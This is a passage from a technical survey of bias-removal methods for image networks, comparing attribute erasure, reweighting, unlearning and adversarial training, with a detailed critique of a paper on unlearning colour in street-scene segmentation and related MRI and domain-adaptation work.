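Shkabrii and colleagues prove that when the task head is linear, the gap between the groups' average outputs is at most a constant times √(d × HSIC), where d is the number of features in the fair part. They acknowledge that a nonlinear probe can still recover the attribute from that part. On the celebrity photographs, the method still narrowed the gap to 28.0 points when 30% of the gender labels were missing, but it gave no benefit when 30% were wrong.

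### Erasure in a kernel space

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) combines kernels with the deletion of directions. It takes the cosines of many random combinations of the features, averages these cosines for each group, and deletes the directions in which the averages differ. Using cosines can expose differences that do not appear in the original averages. In the example with women at 0 or 1 and men at 0.5, cos(2πz) equals 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

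The guarantee covers only the statistics that the method equalizes, which are group averages in the simplest version. Full independence would require these statistics to capture every difference between the groups. On the biographies, the method reduced the largest gap in true positive rates for any profession from 47.3 to 41.5 points. With five earlier erasers, including LEACE and two that use an adversary, the largest gap was between 45.2 and 49.3 points. But LEACE had a slightly smaller typical gap across professions, 14.5 points compared with 15.2 for this method.

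Erasing features after training can also leave them poorly matched to the task head. On hospital records, KINDER reached 92.0% accuracy when trained together with the original head, but 80.6% with a new linear head. This is a point in favour of methods that operate during training, as adversaries do.

### Giving rare examples more weight

A network tends to learn the rule "red means zero" because so few examples contradict it. Giving those examples more weight addresses the problem without removing anything from the features. Nam and colleagues did this without attribute labels, by using their observation that networks learn a harmful bias first.

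They train two networks at once. The first uses a loss that makes it more biased:

(1 − pʳ) / r

where p is the probability that it gives to the correct label and r is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies each example's gradient by pʳ. If r is 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on examples that it already finds easy, such as red zeros.

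The second network learns from the same images, but each has the weight

weight = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that image. Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives it 0.99, as it might for a red zero, the weight is 0.01. If the biased network gives it 0.01, as for a red seven, the weight is 0.87.

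The table compares this method with two that do need attribute labels. REPAIR, by Li and Vasconcelos, learns weights that make colour a worse predictor of the digit. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), by Sagawa and colleagues, divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, and minimizes the highest group loss. The accuracies are for test sets in which colour does not predict the digit.

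| Training digits in their class's colour | Ordinary training | Learning from failure | REPAIR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 56.4% | 59.7% |

Surprisingly, the method without colour labels did best. One possible reason is that the groups with unusual colours are tiny. When 99.5% of the digits have their usual colour, only about 300 of 60,000 do not. These are spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour, so each group has about three images, few enough for a network to memorize. The advantage disappeared on one set of corrupted object photographs with the same strength of bias, where Group DRO scored 34.3% and learning from failure 34.1%.

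The first network has to be strongly biased for this to work. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on the 99% dataset was 49.9%, no better than without the method. The method also relies on hard examples being the ones that break the bias, so mislabelled images could receive large weights too. When every example follows the bias, as in the perfectly biased faces and census records, there are no exceptions to give more weight.

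### Changing the head

Last-layer retraining takes even less computation. Kirichenko and colleagues showed on coloured digits that a biased network's features may contain enough shape information for a new last layer to perform well. Training the new layer requires task labels on a set where the attribute doesn't predict the label, and usually attribute labels to check this. The features themselves don't change, so they still contain the attribute. The choice of data is crucial, since refitting on the original biographies nearly doubled the gap that remained after LEACE.

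In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) went further and gave the network a separate head for each value of the attribute. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For five of the classes, 95% of the training images were in colour and the rest in grey; the proportions were reversed for the other five. They then tested on equal numbers of colour and grey images.

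Adversarial training made the network several percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. The most accurate network in the comparison, called domain-independent, has a shared encoder and two separate heads. One head learns only from colour images and the other only from grey ones, so neither can use the presence of colour to tell classes apart. Each head still learns a bias toward some classes, which are 19 times as common as others in its training images. This bias is opposite in the two heads, so adding their scores cancels it, and the network can classify an image without first identifying whether it is colour or grey.

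The adversary's poor result is understandable, because class and colour are strongly linked in the training data. Predictions independent of colour could be at most 55% accurate on that data. The first five classes make up 95% of the colour images but only 5% of the grey ones, yet the network would have to predict those classes equally often for both. Separate heads avoid this conflict, but they also need counterexamples, because a head for red digits can't learn to tell digits apart if all red digits are zeros.

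### Forgetting biased examples

Machine unlearning, in the sense of removing the influence of particular training examples, can also reduce bias. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) choose a biased subset of the training data and try to make the network behave as if it had trained only on the rest. Choosing the subset requires attribute labels or some other way to recognize the bias.

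The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the biased subset and lower it on the remaining data. A second method does the same but puts the changes in small added matrices, which developers can later remove. A third uses a model trained without the biased subset as a reference. It trains the network to match that model on the remaining images and differ from it on the biased ones.

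Researchers put a red square in the corner of half the training images of birds in CIFAR-10, then made a network forget those images. In another experiment, they unlearned the link between gender and smiling in celebrity photographs. They report that demographic parity improved by up to 30% for the red square and 97% for smiling, with little loss of accuracy.

The red square is a favourable case for forgetting, because half the birds don't have one and remain in the training data. If 99% of 60,000 coloured digits followed the bias, forgetting them would leave only 600 for training. Raising the loss on a red zero also penalizes the correct answer, so it discourages the network from using shape as well as colour. Measuring parity alone would not reveal this damage, because a network can satisfy parity while making many mistakes.

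Aylapuram and colleagues also tested an update that uses altered copies of images, such as birds with the red square masked. It estimates how each training example affects the bias, then makes a single correction to the weights. This targets the bias more precisely, but someone has to produce the altered images. They left the update out of the smiling experiment because they had no simple way to make such images.

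### What adversaries still offer

An adversary can learn which differences matter, while a linear eraser uses only averages and a kernel penalty depends on the chosen kernel. An adversary can also be useful when the main training data have no attribute labels. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) train linear adversaries on a separate *concept dataset* of examples with and without the unwanted attribute.

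In one experiment, the MNIST training digits had stripes behind them, at an angle that depended on the digit, and the test digits were ordinary ones. The concept dataset contained either digits or handwritten letters, with and without stripes. With letters, the network never received a digit without stripes during training, yet test accuracy was only about three percentage points lower than with digits. The adversary had gained the missing variation from images unrelated to the task.

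At each training step, the method fits a linear classifier for the attribute and, instead of reversing its gradient, penalizes the squared length of its weight vector. This length should be zero if the features reveal nothing that the classifier can use. The method also calculates how the fitted classifier would change with the encoder, so the classifier does not lag behind as an ordinary adversary does. The features need normalization, because otherwise the encoder could shorten the weight vector just by making its outputs larger.

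Accuracy depended heavily on which layers the adversaries were attached to. In one convolutional network, an adversary on the last hidden layer alone gave 84% accuracy, and adding another on the widest intermediate layer raised it to about 98%. In a deeper network, accuracy ranged from about 20% to 96% depending on the layers chosen. The published table appears to have its training and test columns swapped. Klochkov and colleagues recommend the layers just before the features shrink in size, where the attribute may be easier to separate from useful information.

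LEACE is hard to apply to these wide layers because it needs the covariance between every pair of features. An intermediate layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, can output 800,000 numbers, so the covariance matrix would have 640 billion entries. Erasing the attribute separately at each position in the image would be feasible but would miss information in how features are arranged across positions. A convolutional adversary can learn from these arrangements without calculating the matrix, so it is a natural candidate for networks that label every pixel.

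## Unlearning colour in street-scene segmentation

A self-driving car has to recognise the same street in summer and winter, at noon and at dusk. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Just Drive*, suspected that segmentation networks rely on colours that change with the season and time of day. They therefore applied Kim and colleagues' method to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They knew of no earlier attempt to use it on images this varied.

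### From one label to one per pixel

Their main dataset was Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from a car driving through 50 mostly German cities. Each photograph has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so a full-size output consists of about 2.1 million labels instead of one. The losses change very little. Write yᵢ for the true class of pixel i, n for the number of pixels, and aⱼ for the colour at position j of a colour map with m positions. Then

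Lₜ = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ|Z)

Lₐ = −(1/m) Σ log Q(aⱼ|Z)

where P is the task head's probability for the true class and Q is the bias head's probability for the true colour. The second formula is not even new, because the colour labels that Kim and colleagues used for each digit already formed a map of 7 by 7 positions.

The role of colour changes much more. A street scene contains many colours instead of one, and they give some information about what is in the scene, even in places the training images don't show. A blue area at the top is usually sky, and a green one is usually leaves.

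Suppose leaves and road each cover half of the pixels, and that 90% of leaf pixels are green and 90% of road pixels are grey. A pixel's class then predicts its colour with 90% accuracy and carries 0.53 bits of information about it. Features good enough for perfect segmentation must carry at least that much, so removing all colour information would make it impossible to distinguish leaves from road reliably. This conflict between accuracy and colour removal disappears at test time for the coloured digits but remains on real streets, where a sensible aim is to make the network less dependent on colour rather than to remove colour completely.

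*On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues, 2024) measures how much colour contributes to segmentation on Cityscapes, using mean intersection over union (mIoU), which the next subsection explains. A small network that received the colour of only one pixel at a time scored 11.3%. DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, scored 65.2% when trained on full-colour images and 64.2% when trained and tested on grey ones. On two other datasets, grey and colour images gave practically the same score.

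Hue therefore seems to add little to shape, texture and brightness, and a network should be able to do without it with a small drop in performance. Brightness matters more, since the score fell to 59.9% when Mütze and colleagues removed it and kept hue and saturation. An adversary that predicts red, green and blue levels, as Kim and colleagues' does, also penalises the encoder for keeping brightness.

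Testing is harder too, because Cityscapes has no test set in which colour is unrelated to the class. Trees are green in both the training and validation photographs, so a network that relies on colour can do well on both, although Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei assume that their test data are unbiased. Researchers did not add this bias themselves, so they don't know how strong it is and cannot vary it as they did with the digits.

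### Intersection over union

For each class, *intersection over union* (IoU) compares the pixels that a network assigns to the class with the pixels that really belong to it:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of pixels in the class that it misses. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes.

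Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels. The network labels 120 pixels as "person", and 80 of them are correct. It has 40 false positives and 20 false negatives, so the IoU for "person" is 80/140, or 57%. If everything else counts as one background class, that class has an IoU of 9,860/9,920, or 99.4%, and the mIoU is 78%.

A network that never predicts "person" would still label 99% of the pixels correctly, but its IoU for "person" would be 0 and its mIoU only 49.5%. This is why researchers prefer IoU for street scenes, where pedestrians and traffic lights cover few pixels but matter a great deal. Because mIoU averages over classes equally, a change in the IoU for a small class can affect it as much as the same change in the IoU for road.

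### Where to attach the adversary

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei tested two networks, DeepLabV3 and SegNet. DeepLabV3 starts with an image classifier, here pretrained on ImageNet. A multi-scale module then applies several convolutions side by side. Each combines pixels at a different spacing, which helps the network recognise both near and distant objects. The module joins the results into 1,280 feature maps, after which the network splits into a task head and a bias head.

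SegNet shrinks the image in steps and then enlarges it again. It forks just before the last convolutional layer, where there are 64 feature maps. In both networks, the task head keeps at least one trainable layer, so it can adapt as the features change.

The reversed gradient affects only the layers before the fork, so a late fork lets the adversary influence nearly the whole network. It also prevents colour information from bypassing the adversary. Some segmentation networks, such as U-Net, have skip connections that carry early features directly to later layers, so if the fork were at the deepest layer, colour could still reach the output through them.

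The position of the fork can matter a lot, as it did for Klochkov and colleagues' adversaries, but Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei call theirs arbitrary. They expected an earlier fork to give the same result after longer training but do not report testing this. Kim and colleagues had placed their fork earlier, leaving two residual blocks of ResNet-18 for the task head. Features very close to the output already resemble class scores, so much of the colour information in them may come from the classes themselves. An adversary at that point could then interfere directly with the task.

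Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei first trained the networks briefly without the bias head. They feared that the networks might otherwise fail to converge, because the encoder would have to remove colour before it had learned anything useful about the scene. Training ran for 100 epochs, with class weights to compensate for rare classes. DeepLabV3 was more accurate than SegNet, trained somewhat more steadily, and reached SegNet's lowest loss after 20 epochs, so they used it for the remaining experiments.

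### A gain of 61%, or five points

The experiment compared an ordinary DeepLabV3 with one trained to unlearn colour, both trained on normal Cityscapes photographs. The test images included the 500 normal validation photographs, three altered versions of them (greyscale, inverted colours and random colour jitter), and two further sets with artificial rain and fog. The changes in this table of mIoU scores are calculated from the published values.

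| Test images | Ordinary training | Colour unlearning | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 58.8% | +0.3 | +0.5% |
| Greyscale | 36.2% | 37.5% | +1.3 | +3.6% |
| Inverted | 8.5% | 13.7% | +5.2 | +61.2% |
| Jitter | 33.3% | 34.1% | +0.8 | +2.4% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 38.9% | −0.5 | −1.3% |
| Fog | 52.8% | 54.0% | +1.2 | +2.3% |

The study's best-supported finding is that the ordinary network depended on colour. Its score fell by 22 points on grey versions of the same photographs. Mütze and colleagues' results suggest that a network trained on grey images would do almost as well as one trained in colour, so the ordinary network had learned to use information it could have done without.

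The evidence for unlearning is much weaker. *Just Drive* reports an improvement of up to 61% in its abstract and 62% in its conclusion. Both figures refer to the 5.2-point rise on inverted images, which is large in relative terms because the starting score was so low. Even after unlearning, the network lost 45 of its 58.8 points when the images were inverted. Without the inverted images, the average relative gain is 1.5%, or 0.6 points.

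Inversion is also an odd test of reliance on colour, because it reverses brightness as well as changing hue. It replaces each value v, on a scale from 0 to 255, with 255 − v, so green leaves become magenta and a bright sky becomes dark. This only reverses the sign of the differences between pixel values, although Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei write that it maximises them. Greyscale images are a more direct test, because they remove hue and keep brightness. The gain on greyscale images was 1.3 points.

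Both networks did badly on inverted images. The ordinary network's loss was 3.11, and colour unlearning reduced it to 2.42. Giving all 20 classes equal probability would produce a loss of about 3.0, assuming natural logarithms, so by this measure the ordinary network was slightly worse than a uniform guess and the one trained to unlearn colour was only moderately better.

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei repeated the experiment on SYNTHIA, a set of 9,400 computer-generated street scenes. They kept similar consecutive images together when splitting the data so that the validation set would not contain near-copies of training images. Unlearning brought no clear benefit. Inversion harmed both networks about equally, and the ordinary network was slightly more robust to jitter.

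The altered colours did less damage on SYNTHIA than on Cityscapes, perhaps because the lighting in SYNTHIA varies more. If so, the ordinary network had already learned to rely less on particular colours, which left less for the adversary to correct. This would also suggest that varied training images may make unlearning unnecessary.

### Pedestrians, roads and sky

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei also grouped the classes into seven categories. For example, cars and trucks both count as vehicles, so mistaking one for the other does not lower the vehicle score. The table shows how many percentage points each category gained or lost through unlearning.

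| Category | Original | Inverted | Jitter | Greyscale | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat surfaces, such as roads | −0.5 | +23.0 | −5.7 | −3.0 | −16.8 | −2.0 |
| Construction | +0.4 | +20.0 | +7.5 | +2.5 | −8.1 | +1.1 |
| Objects | +1.3 | +4.9 | +1.3 | −0.3 | +3.4 | +1.9 |
| Nature | −0.1 | +31.0 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +9.5 | +5.3 |
| Sky | −0.8 | +2.3 | −2.8 | −6.8 | +5.6 | +1.3 |
| Humans | +1.3 | −3.8 | +12.5 | +9.6 | +7.1 | +1.3 |
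| Vehicles | +0.5 | +9.9 | +11.2 | +15.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

The paper describes the unlearned network as "unanimously better" at recognising humans, but on inverted images unlearning lowered the score for humans from 13.9% to 10.1%. This was the only test in which that score fell, yet it produced the paper's headline gain, which came mainly from vegetation, roads and buildings. The paper also says that results for flat surfaces were consistently worse, but their score rose by 23 points on inverted images.

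Unlearning colour improved results for humans and vehicles on jittered and grey images. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that people and vehicles have distinctive shapes, which a network can use when colour is unreliable. Another possible reason is that clothes and cars come in many colours, so colour is of little help in identifying these classes. Roads and sky have more typical colours, so a network that relies less on colour may segment them less accurately. Either explanation fits the poorer results for roads and sky on grey images.

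In the rain, the score for flat surfaces fell from 71.9% to 55.1%, while the score for humans rose from 48.5% to 55.6%. A car needs to recognise both the road and the people on it, so an average over categories is weak evidence of whether the second network would be safer.

### Chance and the choice of epoch

*Just Drive* gives a single score for each network and test set, and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. Mütze and colleagues trained each network several times. When they tested a network on the kind of images it had trained on, the standard deviation across runs was typically about half a point. For networks trained on only texture or shape and tested on normal photographs, it was between 1 and 3 points.

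The altered photographs in *Just Drive* also differ from the training images, so a similar spread seems likely. If scores on inverted images have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. A gain of 5.2 points would then be suggestive but not conclusive, and the gains of about one point elsewhere could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear how Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei chose the epoch for each score. They tracked the loss on the altered images throughout training and list the "minimum loss" for each set, so they may have picked the best epoch separately for each kind of alteration, though they do not say so. They also suggest that the small number of rainy images may have hindered convergence, which would make little sense if they used those images only for a final test.

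Choosing epochs in this way can raise scores considerably. *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) trained networks on SYNTHIA and tested them on Cityscapes. In one case, the result was 42.1% when the epoch was chosen by SYNTHIA validation score and 45.7% when it was chosen by Cityscapes score. The paper calls the first procedure the scientifically clean one, since developers cannot use images from conditions they have not yet encountered. If both networks in *Just Drive* had the same advantage, the comparison would not necessarily favour unlearning, but a network whose score fluctuated more would benefit more.

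The learning rate can matter even more than the epoch. In the same experiments on SYNTHIA, four learning rates gave similar scores on the training domain, between 68.8% and 70.6%, but scores on Cityscapes ranged from 34.4% to 42.5%. An ordinary training setting that barely affects the usual validation score can therefore produce a five-point difference on altered images.

It is also uncertain whether the adversary removed colour. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei treat a rising loss in the bias head as a possible sign of success, but they did not train a new probe on the frozen features. A useful control would train the same network against a bias head that has to predict the colours of a different photograph. If this produced similar gains, they would come from the extra disturbance during training, not from unlearning colour.

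### Rain and fog on familiar streets

The rain and fog sets in *Just Drive* appear closer to real driving, but most of their scenes were probably in the training data. The rain set has 295 images. Hu, Fu and colleagues had added artificial rain to the same number of Cityscapes scenes in *Depth-attentional Features for Single-image Rain Removal* (2019), using 262 for training and 33 for testing. The fog set has 550 images. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) describes a foggy Cityscapes set of the same size, with 498 images from the training split.

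Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei write that the rain and fog were added to "the normal Cityscapes training data". If they used all the scenes in both collections, the networks had already trained on clear versions of about nine in ten of those scenes, with the same labels. This could explain why the ordinary network scored slightly higher for flat surfaces in fog (94.3%) than on the original validation photographs (93.6%), although fog should make roads harder to recognise.

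Both networks would have had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But the two tests would then measure whether a network recognises familiar streets in new weather, which is easier than recognising new streets.

The fog is at least relevant to colour. In the standard model that Hu and colleagues use, fog replaces a share of each pixel's colour with pale light:

share = 1 − e^(−βd)

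where d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. If β is 0.01 per metre, the share is 39% at 50 metres and 63% at 100 metres. Distant objects lose most of their colour and contrast, while near ones change little. A network that depended less on colour should therefore do better at a distance, and comparing scores at different distances would be a more informative test than the overall gain of 1.2 points.

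### Repainting the training images

A simpler way to make colour less useful is to change it during training. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, gave each class in a training image a random colour and blended this painted version with the photograph:

new image = α × painted version + (1 − α) × photograph

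They did this to half the images in each batch. For the network discussed here, a version of DeepLab with a ResNet-50 encoder, they drew α at random between 0.70 and 0.99. A car might be mostly purple in one image and mostly green in another, so colour would no longer reliably indicate its class.

The network's mIoU on normal Cityscapes images hardly changed, falling from 76.6% to 76.1%. With altered colour saturation it rose from 41.7% to 60.5%, with altered brightness from 59.8% to 68.8%, and in artificial fog from 56.2% to 61.0%. The method did not help in snow, where mIoU fell from 12.9% to 10.6%.

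Robustness depended on how the images were repainted. When Kamann and colleagues replaced half the images entirely with painted versions (α = 1), the network learned to label both kinds of image but was no more robust to other alterations. They suspect it treated photographs and paintings as two separate domains. Painting each class in its average real colour did not help either, presumably because this preserves the link between colour and class.

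These gains are much larger than those in *Just Drive*, even though the network was stronger to begin with. The two studies used different networks and alterations, so their results don't show how the methods would compare under equal conditions. But repainting needs no second network or adversarial training, and it uses labels already available for the segmentation task. On the present evidence, it is the better method to try first.

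Simple colour changes do not always help, however. *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* found that adding colour jitter to random cropping lowered the score from 35.4% to 34.2% for networks transferred from SYNTHIA to Cityscapes. Computer-generated streets differ from real ones in more than colour. Jitter would probably do better on the jittered images in *Just Drive*, where training and testing would involve the same kind of change.

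Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest repainting as a possible complement to their method, but leave to future work whether it would increase or reduce the benefit of unlearning. They also acknowledge that their method requires developers to know the bias in advance, and that the real problem may be more complicated than "simply penalising a colour value".

No direct follow-up seems to have answered these questions, but related work has continued to alter the training images. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, divided each image into irregular cells and gave the cells the styles of different paintings. They matched the mean and standard deviation of the image's features to those of a painting, then turned the features back into an image. Object outlines stayed roughly in place, so the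 original labels still applied.

Hamscher and colleagues found that networks trained on these images relied less on texture and were more robust to noise, low contrast and other alterations. The networks' accuracy on normal photographs dropped modestly, and the drop was smaller when only some of the cells changed style. These results held for both a convolutional network and a transformer, on Cityscapes and on a more varied collection of indoor and outdoor photographs.

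They also measured reliance on shape directly:

shape score = (I_S/S) / (I_S/S + I_T/T)

I_S is the network's mIoU on images with most of the texture smoothed away, and I_T is its mIoU on images cut into pieces and shuffled, which destroys shapes. S and T are typical mIoU values on these two tests, 26.0% and 36.4% for Cityscapes. The formula gives 0.5 for a network with typical scores on both tests, and 0.67 if only its score on the shuffled images drops to half the typical value. Because the smoothed images keep their colours, the formula does not measure reliance on colour, but a similar comparison could.

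### Planting a bias in segmentation data

Researchers can test segmentation in the same controlled way that Colored MNIST tests digit recognition. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) used photographs of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. A network had to outline each bird and label its type. In one training set, all four combinations of type and background were equally common. In the other, type and background matched in 95% of images. The test set was balanced in both cases, so the background did not predict the bird's type.

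They divided the pixels of each bird into those the network labelled correctly, those it labelled as the other type of bird, and those it labelled as background. This breakdown separates very different errors that can produce the same IoU. If a network outlines a water bird perfectly but labels it a land bird, its IoU for water birds on that image is 0, the same as if it had missed the bird completely. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei had wanted a similar analysis, since mistaking a pedestrian for road is more dangerous than mistaking one for a cyclist.

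The next table gives the results for a U-Net with a ResNet-50 encoder, as percentages of all bird pixels. The groups in Group DRO are the four combinations of bird and background. Background mixing changes parts of the background but not the bird.

| Training method | Wrong type, balanced training | Missed, balanced training | Wrong type, biased training | Missed, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
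| Ordinary | 5.7% | 2.6% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Group DRO | 5.4% | 3.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Background mixing | 5.1% | 3.4% | 11.7% | 4.5% |

Training on the biased set more than doubled the share of pixels labelled as the wrong type of bird, but the network missed only slightly more of each bird. It could still find the bird but used the background to decide its type. Neither Group DRO nor background mixing helped much. With a transformer encoder, Group DRO gave more pixels the wrong type than ordinary training did (11.5% compared with 10.0%), and background mixing made no difference.

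Achara and colleagues' design would suit a test of an adversary, though they did not run one. They also used photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors, with outlines for each animal. Someone could tint most of the cats orange and most of the dogs grey in the training images, vary how strongly colour is linked to animal, and then test on every combination of the two. Unlike the inverted street scenes, this test would change only the animals' colour, and we would know how much that colour should matter.

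## Evidence from other pixel-level tasks

*Just Drive* found only small gains from unlearning colour in street scenes, except for a larger gain on inverted images. Other researchers have attached adversaries to segmentation networks to remove other attributes, such as the scanner that took a medical image or the gender of the person in a photograph. Some also measured where in the network the attribute remained.

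### From a video game to real streets

Labelling every pixel of a street photograph by hand is slow, so several groups trained networks on computer-generated scenes and adapted them to real ones. A common source is GTA5, a set of 24,966 labelled frames from a video game. The target is usually Cityscapes, and the network receives its training photographs without labels. The attribute to remove is the domain, meaning whether an image is generated or real.

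Hoffman, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *FCNs in the Wild*, attached the adversary to the last layer of features before the pixel predictions. It guesses the domain separately at every position of the feature map, where each position summarises the surrounding region of the image. They argued that comparing whole images would lose too much information, but did not test this. If the adversary gives a region a probability q of being computer-generated, the encoder minimizes

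−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

This is the confusion loss for an attribute with two values.

The adversary raised the mIoU on Cityscapes from 21.1% to 25.5%. Roads, buildings and pavements accounted for about three quarters of the gain, while the scores for cars and poles fell. Adding a rule that kept each class's share of the image within the range found in the game frames raised the mIoU further, to 27.1%.

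In another experiment, closer to the problem that motivated *Just Drive*, they trained a network on generated scenes from one season and adapted it to another. Averaged over six pairs of seasons, mIoU rose from 61.5% to 64.2%. The largest gain was for autumn to winter, where mIoU rose from 51.9% to 59.6%, and about two fifths of that gain came from fences. Results became slightly worse for two of the six pairs. Unlike colour unlearning, this method needs images from the new season during training.

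Tsai, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation*, moved the adversary to the output, where it sees only the map of predicted class probabilities. Game frames and photographs look different, but both tend to have road at the bottom and sky at the top. With a stronger network than Hoffman's, mIoU was 36.6% without adaptation, 39.3% with an adversary on the features and 41.4% with one on the output maps. A second output adversary, on predictions made from an earlier layer, raised mIoU to 42.4%. The same network trained on labelled Cityscapes photographs scored 65.1%, so adaptation closed about a fifth of the gap.

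The feature adversary was also much harder to tune. It added 2.7 points at the best of four weights, but at the other three the network scored between 32.8% and 35.9%, below the unadapted baseline. Someone without labelled photographs from the target domain could easily have chosen one of those three. The output adversary scored between 40.1% and 41.4% at all four weights. Changing the form of the adversarial loss raised its score from 41.4% to 44.1%.

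An output adversary suits people who want accuracy more than those who want to remove domain information from the features, which it does not try to do. It would also be a poor choice when the bias is colour, because it would penalise a correct map of leaves and roads for revealing where the image is green and grey.

Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, did without a domain classifier. They gave the network two task heads, trained both on the labelled scenes, and measured how much they disagreed on the unlabelled ones:

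d = (1/K) Σ |p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ|

where p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the probabilities that the two heads give to class k. With two classes, heads that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have a disagreement of 0.3. Training adjusts the heads to increase d and the encoder to reduce it. The encoder therefore learns to avoid features for which two heads that agree on the labelled scenes could give different answers.

The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes for the three studies. The last column shows the result of each study's final method, with a range where Saito and colleagues tried three settings. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the studies used different networks and, for SYNTHIA, also averaged over different sets of classes.

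| Study | Labelled scenes | No adaptation | Domain adversary on features | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | GTA5 | 21.1% | 25.5% | 27.1% |
| Hoffman and colleagues | SYNTHIA | 14.7% | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| Tsai and colleagues | GTA5 | 36.6% | 39.3% | 42.4% |
| Tsai and colleagues | SYNTHIA | 38.6% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Saito and colleagues | GTA5 | 22.2% | 32.8% | 38.1–39.7% |
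| Saito and colleagues | SYNTHIA | 23.4% | 32.5% | 36.3–37.3% |

Saito and colleagues also tried a gradient reversal layer instead of alternating updates. This version scored 39.9% when adapting from GTA5, as good as the alternating version, but only 34.8% when adapting from SYNTHIA.

Their gains look the largest, but they started from a low baseline. An average can also hide serious losses in individual classes. With an older network, their method raised mIoU from 24.9% to 28.8%, but the score for people fell from 52.1% to 25.2% and the score for traffic signs from 13.0% to 0.6%. In the average, these losses were more than offset by the score for roads, which rose from 25.9% to 86.4%.

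These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Self-training, in which a network learns from its own confident predictions on the target images, has since become a common alternative. The early results still show that an adversary can help a segmentation network when the two domains differ greatly and the network initially performs badly.

### Unlearning the scanner

Brain images from different scanners differ in contrast and noise, and a network can easily learn to tell the scanners apart. *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2021) used the confusion loss to remove information about the scanner, updating the scanner classifier and then the encoder in every batch.

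For comparison, they trained a version with gradient reversal on data from two scanners. Its scanner classifier ended up only 7.2% accurate. Reversing its answers, as in the small example with z = −c, would have made it right 92.8% of the time, so the encoder had not removed the scanner information.

The first task was to predict people's ages from scans in three datasets. Unlearning reduced the accuracy of a scanner classifier from 96% to 34%, where chance is 33%. The average error in predicted age also fell on the two smaller datasets, from 4.19 to 3.90 years and from 2.89 to 2.56. Most of that improvement came from giving each scanner equal weight in the task loss, which on its own lowered the errors to 3.90 and 2.62.

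For segmentation, they trained a U-Net to divide slices of the brain into grey matter, white matter and fluid. The scans came from two collections, UK Biobank and OASIS. They measured overlap with the Dice score:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The Dice score is always at least as high as IoU. The pedestrian with an IoU of 57% in the earlier example has a Dice score of 73%.

They tried the adversary at the bottleneck (where the feature map is smallest), at the last convolutional layer, and at both. They then trained a separate classifier to predict the scanner from the last layer.

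| Adversary attached to | Dice, Biobank | Dice, OASIS | Scanner read from last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.906 | 0.915 | 100% |
| Bottleneck | 0.871 | 0.882 | 100% |
| Last convolutional layer | 0.910 | 0.916 | 51% |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.912 | 55% |

The bottleneck adversary lowered Dice by more than three points, yet the scanner was still fully readable at the end of the network. The natural explanation is that the skip connections carried the scanner information around the bottleneck. The table can't confirm this because it doesn't report scanner accuracy at the bottleneck, where some of the information may have remained.

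With the adversary on the last layer, removing scanner information did not lower Dice, but it did not clearly raise it either. Dinsdale and colleagues value the removal mainly as an assurance that measurements such as white matter volume do not depend on the scanner. That assurance is limited here because software produced the reference labels. If the software's labels vary with the scanner, a network that predicts them accurately will reproduce that variation.

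Unlearning was more useful when few of the OASIS scans had labels, and Dinsdale and colleagues plot a large improvement in this situation. An ordinary network scored 0.836 on OASIS when trained only on Biobank, and 0.915 when trained with labels from both datasets. The only label needed to train the adversary is which scanner produced each image, so it can learn from scans that nobody has segmented.

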